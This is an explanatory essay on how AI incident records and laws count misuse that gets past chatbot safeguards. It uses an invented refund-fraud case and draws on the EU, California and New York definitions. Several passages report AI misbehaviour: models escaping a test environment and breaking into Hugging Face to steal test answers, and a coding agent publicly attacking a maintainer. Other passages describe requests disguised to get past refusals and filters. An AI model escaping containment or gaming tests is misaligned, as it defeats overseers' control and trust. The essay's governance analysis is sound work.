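# When misuse gets past an AI safeguard: counting the safeguard's failure or the harm as the incident

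## The parties, the events and the two ways of counting

An AI incident record describes an occasion on which an AI system did harm, nearly did harm, or failed in a way someone thought worth recording. Companies keep these records in their own logs, regulators collect them from companies, and a few public databases compile them from news stories and volunteers' reports. Misuse makes the records harder to write. When people use an AI system to do harm or break its rules of use, a safeguard is usually in place to stop them. If it fails, the record-keeper can count either the failure or the harm that followed as the incident. The record-keeper must also name a cause, which might be the safeguard, the model, one of the companies or the person who misused the system.

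In an invented case, an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot. The company that built the underlying language model is the developer, and the shop, which offers the model to the public in a product, is the deployer. One company is often both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A third firm sells the shop a filter that screens what the chatbot writes before anyone reads it. A fraudster gets the chatbot to write messages that promise a refund in return for a small "release fee", the filter lets them through, and 200 people lose money.

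The story contains five separate events:

1. The attempt: the fraudster asks for the messages, perhaps dressing the request up as a training exercise for shop staff.
2. The model's compliance: the model writes them instead of refusing.
3. The filter's miss: the filter scores the text as harmless and passes it.
4. The sending: the fraudster copies the text into a messaging service that none of the three companies runs.
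5. The loss: 200 people pay.

The attempt, the compliance and the miss take seconds, and they leave traces on machines that the shop and its suppliers control. The sending and the losses may take days and happen out of the companies' sight, so hardly anyone can see all five events.

The same gap appears in real cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes banning a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, whose users wrote and translated messages to the targets of romance, investment and gambling scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI could read what the scammers had typed, but it had much less information about what happened afterwards on WhatsApp and Telegram. Based on the scammers' own chats, it thought they might have dealt with hundreds of targets. It also found mentions of victims who had lost thousands of dollars,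 but it could not verify them and does not know the total.

### Safeguards and how they fail

A safeguard, also called a guardrail, is any measure intended to stop or detect misuse of an AI system. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, uses the word more narrowly, for technical interventions by the developers of the most advanced models. That would leave out the shop's filter, which a third firm made and the shop bought, so the wider sense suits the chatbot case better. Safeguards tend to come in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

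A demand on a safeguard is any occasion when it should act, whether or not it succeeds. A miss is misuse that a safeguard should have stopped or reported but did not. The chatbot case has at least two misses, one by the model, which should have refused, and one by the filter meant to screen the model's output.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard fails when a model does not refuse, and it can fail partially. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might show that its safeguards keep risk low. The developer pays testers to get round the safeguards and grades each answer they extract from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. If a chatbot refuses to write a scam message but gives tips on writing a persuasive refund notice,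 its answer would score between 0 and 1, so anyone counting failures has to choose a cut-off.

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that scores text and blocks whatever looks harmful. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that runs one filter on every request and another on the request and answer together. A filter fails when it doesn't block a harmful message, and the shop's log won't reveal the failure, because a scam message that scored as harmless looks like any other message that did. Somebody has to learn of the miss another way, from a test, a tip or a victim.

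Monitoring works more slowly. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe companies running heavier classifiers over conversations that a first filter has flagged, and rechecking stored logs from time to time. Monitoring can detect misuse without stopping it, because a flag has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests bring a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviews the worst cases and reports the user to the authorities. Any of these steps can stall, partly because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, staff have a great many alerts to sort.

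The safeguard may also never have existed. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that AI companies offer for models already in use, notes that OpenAI's guardrail framework for AI agents supplies the structure while the application's builder writes the rules. OpenAI also gives builders safety guidance, but its platform does not enforce it. So a shop could launch a chatbot with no filter. No demand would be made on a filter and no miss would be logged, so a count of filter failures would be zero, even though the public would be worse protected than by a bad filter. To call this a safeguard's failure, someone must first decide what the shop should have installed.

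### What each count records

The harm event is the injury, loss or violation of rights that follows, which in the chatbot case means the 200 losses. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) use "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, and call an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. Their definition covers deliberate misuse and financial loss, so the fraud qualifies as an incident, though laws and databases elsewhere define the term differently.

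A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It differs from a safeguard's miss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give the example of an AI system that generates a political deepfake, which social media platforms take down before it spreads. The system's own safeguards missed the deepfake, but the platforms caught it. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim use "hazard" only for a condition of the system, such as a dangerous capability, that exists before anything has happened.

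Whether the safeguard held and whether harm followed are separate facts, which gives four outcomes:

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard held** | The filter blocks the messages and the fraudster gives up. Neither count records it. | The filter blocks the messages, the fraudster gets them written elsewhere, and 200 people lose money. Only a harm count can record it. |
| **Safeguard failed** | The filter passes the messages, but a phone network blocks them and nobody pays. Only a failure count records it. | The filter passes the messages and 200 people lose money. Both counts record it. |

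In one journalistic experiment, safeguards failed but no harm followed. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, described how Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding used five chatbots to generate phishing emails and tested nine of the emails on 108 older Americans who had agreed to take part. About 11 percent clicked. Nobody lost anything, because the test took no money or bank details. A failure count would include each chatbot that should have refused but wrote the email anyway, while a harm count would include nothing, even though the people who clicked had come within a step or two of a loss.

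OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the nearest real case to the cell where the safeguard held but harm still occurred. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's plan but did not establish how much harm it did. The case doesn't fit the cell exactly, because the safeguards stopped the request for a plan but not the editing of the reports.

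A harm count includes such cases only if its scope is wide enough. If the shop's filter stops the fraudster, who then writes the messages by hand, the 200 losses belong in a tally of fraud but not in a tally of AI incidents. If the fraudster uses another company's chatbot instead, both tallies should include the losses.

The FBI's annual report on internet crime is a wide harm count. Its figures for 2025 were the first to count AI-related scams separately, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Victims know what they lost, but they seldom know whether a model wrote the message, let alone whose filter let it through. The bureau cautions that the AI figures may be too low, as iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

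Neither count includes cases where the safeguard worked and no harm occurred. Developers do log these cases and, confusingly, may also call them incidents. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, a classifier that blocks a harmful request "logs the incident". Without such entries, nobody can work out what share of demands a safeguard misses.

Neither way of counting has a natural unit. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether harm spread over many people is one incident or many, and whether a recurring failure counts once or every time. The chatbot fraud could be one incident or 200 if we count harm, and it could be counted as one weak filter or as many misses as there were messages if we count failures.

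### Which event, and what cause

Choosing which event to record leaves its cause open. A record-keeper who enters the 200 losses can name the fraudster, the model, the filter or the shop as the cause. One who enters the filter's miss has much the same choice, because the miss may be due to the filter firm's training data, a setting the shop chose or the fraudster's ingenuity.

The two questions are still easy to confuse. Wei and Heim distinguish definitions of an incident based on effects from those based on causes, and some writers who define incidents by their causes use "incident" and "failure" interchangeably. Anyone who logs a "filter failure" has picked an event and also suggested a cause. The suggested cause needs separate justification, starting with the but-for test of whether the harm would have happened without that event.

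Professional habit influences which event people count as the incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts safety reporting, which starts from harm, with conventional security reporting, which assumes that an attacker exploits a weakness in a system and that the system's operator is the victim. Security reports therefore need more information about the attacker. The chatbot fraud doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an attacker exploited the shop's system but the people who lost money were 200 strangers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that incident reports should cover who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. In the shop's case, that means finding out who chose the filter, who configured it and who judged the result good enough.

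### What the records are for

The right answers depend partly on what the record is for, and Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on that. The purposes that matter most here are learning, statistics, regulation and blame.

The OECD's *AI Incidents* page puts learning first, saying that operators and policymakers everywhere should be able to learn from incidents others have reported. To learn from an incident, the filter firm wants the exact wording that got past its product. Whether anyone paid the fraudster hardly matters for that purpose. But the wording would also help the next fraudster, and Wei and Heim warn that sharing details of vulnerabilities, and perhaps of misuse, is risky.

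Statistics need a single definition, applied consistently, and a steady supply of cases. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards to give policymakers an evidence base, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor draws its cases from news outlets, which might report the defrauding of two hundred customers but almost certainly would not report a filter failure that harmed nobody.

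A regulator needs a threshold that companies cannot argue their way around. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this gap. Harm is attractive as a threshold because a company will find it harder to dispute that people lost money than what its filter should have caught.

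Assigning blame requires a named party and evidence against it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. Their model of a learning system is the one for American aviation, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. The system removes reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. Protection from blame does not guarantee reports, though. When the railways tried a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 companies took part.

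Suppose the shop's manager had turned down the filter's sensitivity because it kept blocking genuine refund notices. The sentence recording that would be the most useful one in the record for the next shop, but it could also be the most expensive if the 200 victims sued. If the same record has to inform other shops and serve as evidence in the lawsuit, the manager's lawyer will want that sentence removed.

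## What databases and laws define as the incident

Whether the chatbot fraud gets recorded depends on whose definition of an incident applies. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions that databases and legislators use, and found that they differ mainly on whether an event must have caused harm. They are less worried about competing sets of categories, because a database can apply several at once. Conflicting legal definitions cause more trouble because they determine who has to report what.

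The table below applies seven definitions to two versions of the case, one with the 200 losses and one in which a phone network blocks the messages and nobody pays. The model and the filter fail in the same way in both. Three of the definitions come from the OECD and two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. The other four come from laws. Two are from the EU's AI Act, which has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the other two are from California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models.

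| Definition | 200 people lose money | A phone network blocks the messages |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident, as a near harm |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incident, once it is public | Doubtful |
| EU, high-risk systems | Not reportable, because a shop's chatbot is not normally high-risk | Not reportable |
| EU, general-purpose models | Reportable only if the losses count as "serious" | Not reportable |
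| California, SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not reportable | Not reportable |

### The OECD and the public databases

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. This covers harm to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The 200 lost fees are harm to property. Because the definition includes "use", an incident doesn't require a malfunction. A chatbot with no safeguards, working as its builder intended, could still produce an incident if a fraudster used it. If the phone network steps in, the case is a hazard rather than an incident.

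The AI Incident Database originally used a stricter standard of causation. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its founding paper described situations in which AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. The current definition covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". An editor can therefore open an entry based on a credible allegation that a scammer used a chatbot, without first settling what the chatbot contributed.

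Both versions of the fraud fit this definition, provided somebody hears about them. It is less clear how close to harm an event must come to count as a near harm. If the fraudster had generated the messages and then lost interest, the model and filter would have failed just as badly, but the public would have been further from losing money. Sidhu and colleagues list the border between an incident and a near miss among the field's open problems.

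AIAAIC also accepts potential harm, but the event must be "sudden", become public, and amount to a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". The 200 payments are a loss. The blocked messages could have caused harm, but it is hard to call them a disruption or a crisis, and they will not become public unless the phone company discloses them. A fraud that took a few dollars a week for a year might not count as "sudden".

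In all three definitions, a safeguard's failure counts only because of the harm it led to or might have led to. The AI Incident Database would include the blocked messages because 200 people nearly lost money, whether or not the shop had a filter.

### The European Union's serious incident

The AI Act does not define an ordinary incident. Its reporting duties depend on a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) describes as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

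- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's wording closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but uses "incident or malfunctioning" instead of "development, use or malfunction". Because the Act leaves out "use", a company can more easily argue that a system has not malfunctioned if it did what a criminal asked, and that there is therefore nothing to report.

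The list also covers almost only harm that has already happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) treats the branch on fundamental rights as a partial exception, because a company can breach a duty before anyone is harmed.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to report serious incidents. A provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A shop's refund chatbot would not normally be a high-risk system, so its provider would not have to report either version of the fraud under this article.

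The article still matters for misuse because the Commission has explained in some detail how it would read the definition. It published draft guidance on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Suppose the chatbot were high-risk.

#### Malfunction and cause in the draft guidance

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a system malfunctions if any of its functions does not perform as intended. It also malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, both for its intended purpose and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Commission's examples include misclassifications and unexpected behaviour.

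A safeguard's failure can be the malfunction in a serious incident, though nobody has to report it until one of the four results follows. For example, a filter might misclassify a scam message as harmless, or a model might fall short of its stated performance by writing the message even though the provider documented that it would refuse. Because providers write this documentation themselves, one that promises little about resisting fraud is less likely to fall short of it, although its model can still fail the test of performing as intended.

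The draft then counts the malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened had the system worked properly. This is a but-for test, and its focus on the harm's concrete form makes causation easier to establish. The fraudster could have written similar messages by hand, but perhaps not that week, in that wording, to those 200 people.

The draft also accepts indirect causes and gives four examples:

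- A system misreads a medical image and a physician makes the wrong diagnosis.
- A credit-scoring system flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan.
- A system rates a patient as low risk and a doctor overlooks an illness.
- A recruitment system rejects qualified people because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.

In every example, the system makes an error and somebody relies on it, but nobody sets out to abuse the system the way the fraudster does.

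The draft limits both kinds of cause to cases where the user followed the intended purpose or misused the system in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Getting a chatbot to write a scam is clearly foreseeable misuse. But if the fraudster used a trick that no tester had seen before, the provider could call the use unexpected. On that reading, a new bypass would be less likely to be reportable than a known one, even though regulators and other providers would learn more from it. The better reading is that only the type of misuse must be foreseeable, not the exact wording of the prompt, but the draft does not settle this.

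The point at which a loss of money becomes serious is also unclear. For property, the draft suggests considering whether damage has left the thing unusable, and says the amount should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, which makes little sense for a lost fee. Another factor, the effect on people's livelihoods, fits fraud better, but losing a small fee would seldom affect anyone's livelihood. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

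Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects instead that the draft oversimplifies cause by assuming single failures of single systems, each with one effect, and so overlooks harm that builds up from many occurrences. If the fraudster had used ten shops' chatbots and taken 20 fees through each, every provider could truthfully say its share of the harm was minor.

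#### What is in force

The European Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the draft remains the best guide to the Commission's thinking.

Article 73 also may not bind anyone yet. The EU amended the Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation delays the obligations for many high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for others.

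But the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists 2 August 2026 as the date for the reporting duty, so the duty seems formally to have applied since then. However, it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and if the rules that identify those systems do not apply until December 2027, the duty may not apply to anyone before then. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

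The duty to report is more settled for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

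A voluntary code of practice turns the duty into more detailed commitments. According to Gomez and colleagues, its safety chapter singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Ordinary fraud is not on the list. The developer of the shop's model might still have to report the 200 losses as serious harm to property, if it learned of them and if small fees could add up to serious harm. It would not have to report the blocked messages.

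In the best-known case under these rules so far, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case did not involve misuse by a person. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office, and argues that the event was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

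Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) expresses more doubt about whether the Act even covers models that escape from testing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

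### California's critical safety incident

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California joined them that September with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law applies to frontier developers, who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not require reports from a deployer such as the shop or from the filter firm.

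A frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Any one of four things counts as a critical safety incident:

1. **Model weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or removes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
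2. **Catastrophic harm.** There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

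The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

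The chatbot fraud does not qualify. The crimes include theft by false pretense, but a human directed this fraud, asking for the messages and sending them. The sum is also far too small. The FBI's total for AI-related scams in all of 2025 was $893 million, so even a year of reported losses across the United States, treated as one incident, would fall short of the threshold.

The blocked messages are even further from being reportable. Only the deception part of the definition can apply before anyone is harmed, and it concerns a model that deceives its developer. It doesn't cover a user who deceives a model into complying or slips text past a filter. An ordinary bypass is therefore not a critical safety incident, no matter how frequent or easy it is.

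The statute is harder to apply when a bypass yields help with a biological weapon. Read literally, it requires harm to have resulted from the risk, so a developer that spotted the conversation before anyone built anything would have nothing to report. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests otherwise. Its example of a critical incident that calls for immediate notice to law enforcement is a developer's discovery that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. A cautious developer would surely call the police anyway, but the definition does not clearly require it to.

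Other summaries also differ from the statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) omits the deception category, the only one that does not require harm. It also assigns the duty to large frontier developers, whereas the statute assigns it to all frontier developers.

The reporting duty in SB 53 relies on the definition in California's Business and Professions Code, which mentions only death or bodily injury for incidents involving model weights and only frontier models for loss of control. Gomez and colleagues include property damage among the results that make a theft of weights reportable, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) refers to losing control of a "foundation model", a wider category. Gomez and colleagues cite section 1107, which belongs to the bill's whistleblower protections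 in the Labor Code and may be worded differently.

The emphasis on harm came out of negotiation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes the bill's backers had made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless it was amended further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

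The law requires little detail even about reportable incidents. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It need not cover which safeguard failed or why. The public will see still less, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only with anonymised and aggregated information.

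### New York, and the July 2026 breach

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) now uses California's definition, so the answers for the chatbot fraud are the same under both laws. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of RAISE tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has adopted the same four categories in SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The laws in all three states therefore have the same gap in their wording.

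Arnold and Llerena tested the shared definition on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the models to an environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the part of the definition covering deception could still apply.

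The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every means available to finish the task. The test was not designed to provoke a real attack on an outside company, so the exception for evaluations probably does not apply. The last condition, that the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet because stealing test answers is far from causing mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws may not have required a report. A user's successful bypass has no realistic chance of meeting the only part of the definition that does not require harm, since even an unreleased model's break-in at another company may not meet it.

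### A test of reporting criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked whether criteria like these catch the events they are supposed to catch. They did not test the statutes directly. They built a framework of their own, drawing on AI regulation and on reporting rules in other fields, to decide whether an incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

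1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does an existing exemption, such as one for military uses, rule it out?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates at once, with or without harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should treat them as a group?
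5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has it done irreversible damage that affects other countries?
8. If the harm was narrowly averted, did the incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The team applied the criteria to ten real cases, asking which criterion would trigger a response and what evidence would have been available at the time. The possible verdicts were to escalate the incident, issue a lower-level alert, or discard it. The team then varied the facts to see when the verdict changed.

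Five cases escalated. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool in an espionage campaign. In another, users made large numbers of sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok. The other three were psychological harm among chatbot users and two influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence. Two cases led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

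The team discarded three cases. It excluded one about military targeting because the framework didn't cover that subject, and an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. It excluded the Tumbler Ridge school shooting because it saw AI as a possible means of detection rather than a cause.

The Grok case escalated because the framework grouped the images together instead of rating each one separately. Users produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and a single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity. The paper is not quite consistent about this escalation, since the severity criterion requires Level 4, but the paper also reports that the case never rose above Level 3 in any one category of harm.

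Of the four weaknesses that Gomez and colleagues identify in current rules, the requirement of confirmed harm matters most for misuse. A rule with this requirement often does not apply, because it applies only when one party knows both the harm and its cause. A developer can see that its model has helped with a weapon, or that someone has taken the model's weights, but the harm takes place outside its systems, and the people who could confirm it cannot see what caused it. In the chatbot fraud, likewise, the companies hold the logs and only the victims know the losses.

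That argument is persuasive, but the ten cases do little to prove it. The team selected them from documented public incidents, so the sample could not include events that only a developer saw and never disclosed, or show how many there are. The verdicts also involved judgement calls, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might make them differently.

A developer's logs may not contain every safeguard failure either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, though these were operational incidents in general and not cases of misuse.

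### Whether companies should report failures that harmed nobody

If waiting for harm hides so much, companies could instead report safeguard failures as they find them. The main objection is that this would produce too many reports. At Grok's peak rate, one report per image would mean about 160,000 reports a day from a single product. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Most of them are not misusing anything, but the figure shows how many cases even a rare event can produce in a very large user base. Gomez and colleagues concede that escalation becomes meaningless if a condition like this triggers it constantly.

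The European Commission gives a similar reason for limiting reports to serious incidents. It argues that authorities could otherwise receive a flow of information on events that need no action from them. Reporting also takes work for companies, and AI rules add to existing ones. Under the draft guidance, a provider that has already reported an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure under the EU's cybersecurity directive may have to report it again under the AI Act. Staff who have to report harmless misses also have less time to repair the safeguard.

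A duty to report every miss would also reward companies for not looking for them. Firms find many of their misses by testing, so the company that tests most diligently would file the most reports and look the least safe. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a similar incentive to do fewer risk assessments if they must report only when an assessment finds something and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments. Voluntary disclosure has a similar flaw, since the firms that disclose attract the scrutiny.

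Arnold and Llerena still want more reporting before harm occurs. They point out that current laws require a company to establish deception or increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help others determine whether either was present. If reports are required only after mass casualties, the government also learns little that it would not already know. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody was hurt, and would consider adding events that expose safety or security failures.

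To limit the reporting burden, they suggest periodic reports for most events and, where speed matters, a short notice followed later by the details. Companies could also anonymise and combine their reports.

Gomez and colleagues would also keep the list of harmless but reportable events short. They would escalate an event before it causes harm only when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no one party can see both the danger and its result. For continuous, low-level problems, they propose that a company measure how often the problem occurs and report an abnormal rise.

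The objection about volume is a good one against filing a report for every miss, but much weaker against reporting a short list of grave events or a periodic rate, neither of which would overwhelm a regulator. A short list would leave out the failure of the shop's filter, because a refund scam is far less grave than a stolen model or help with a weapon. Only a rate would include it, but companies would need to agree on what counts as a miss, then collect enough data to know what is normal. Gomez and colleagues expect that to take sustained work and probably require developers to pool data. Until then, each company would choose its own baseline, and a rise that one firm reported might be considered normal at another.

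## What each way of counting does to the numbers

Even if companies agreed on what counts as a miss, their totals could still mislead. For example, two hypothetical firms might each run a chatbot that faces 1,000 attempts at misuse a month. Firm A's safeguard stops 950 and misses 50, two of which lead to harm. Firm B has no safeguard, so all 1,000 get through and 40 lead to harm. At both firms, 4 percent of the attempts that get through lead to harm, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the safeguard.

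| Per month (invented figures) | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that get through | 50 | 1,000 |
| Safeguard failures | 50 | 0 |
| Harm events | 2 | 40 |
| Misses per demand | 5% | No rate |
| Harm events per attempt | 0.2% | 4% |

Counting safeguard failures makes B look perfect and A look poor, but A does 20 times better when harm events are counted. A regulator that ranked the firms by failures would reward B for having no filter, and A could match B's score next month by switching its own off.

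The usual remedy is to turn the count into a rate. A's safeguard missed 50 of 1,000 attempts, or 5 percent. A larger firm whose safeguard missed 1,000 of 100,000 attempts would have 20 times as many failures as A but a better safeguard, with a miss rate of 1 percent.

B has no such rate, because without a safeguard there are no demands to divide by. Entering 0 percent would rank B ahead of every firm with a filter. Entering 100 percent would better reflect the danger to the public, but it would count a missing safeguard as a failed one. Both firms have a rate of harm events per attempt, but B is unlikely to know its own, because with no filter or monitoring it can't tell the 1,000 attempts from ordinary traffic.

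Firms can also make a miss rate look better by padding the number of demands. If A counted another 9,000 crude requests that any filter would block, its rate would drop from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, though the same 50 attempts would still get through.

### Better auditing, worse numbers

Firm A will not know about all 50 of its misses. If its auditors find 30 percent of them, it records 15. If the firm then hires more reviewers and they find 80 percent, it records 40, nearly three times as many, with no change in safety.

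Switching to a rate doesn't solve this, since A can only calculate one from the misses it knows about. Its apparent miss rate would rise from 1.6 percent (15 of 965 known demands) to 4 percent (40 of 990), while the true rate stayed at 5 percent. If A also improved its filter and halved its true misses to 25, the better auditors would find 20 of them. A's record would then look worse than when it knew of only 15, even though its filter had improved.

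Chemical companies have faced this problem. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) notes in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide* (2022) that when a company starts a programme for reporting near misses, an initial rise in reports is a good sign, because staff have become more alert.

Something similar seems to happen in mining. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) studied 24,910 American mines and found that reported near misses were 67 percent higher in the year after a fatal event, after adjusting for hours worked. Injuries did not rise in the same way. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries should have risen too, so the more likely explanation is that a death made people more willing to report near misses.

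Public databases have even less control over what reaches them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices. But according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, nobody can work out from these reports how often devices fail, partly because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how often people use each device. MIT charts the AI Incident Database by type of risk and gives a similar caution about voluntary reports. Malicious use is the largest category in its charts, and most of that is fraud and manipulation. That may be because fraud is common, or because journalists and volunteers readily recognise it.

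Harm counts have the same weakness. The FBI's tally of AI-related scams starts in 2025 because that was the first year it counted them separately, though such scams existed earlier.

### Small numbers and chance

The main statistical advantage of counting misses is that there are more of them than harm events. Suppose Firm A retrains its filter and halves its true miss rate. It can now expect 25 misses a month instead of 50, and one harm event instead of two.

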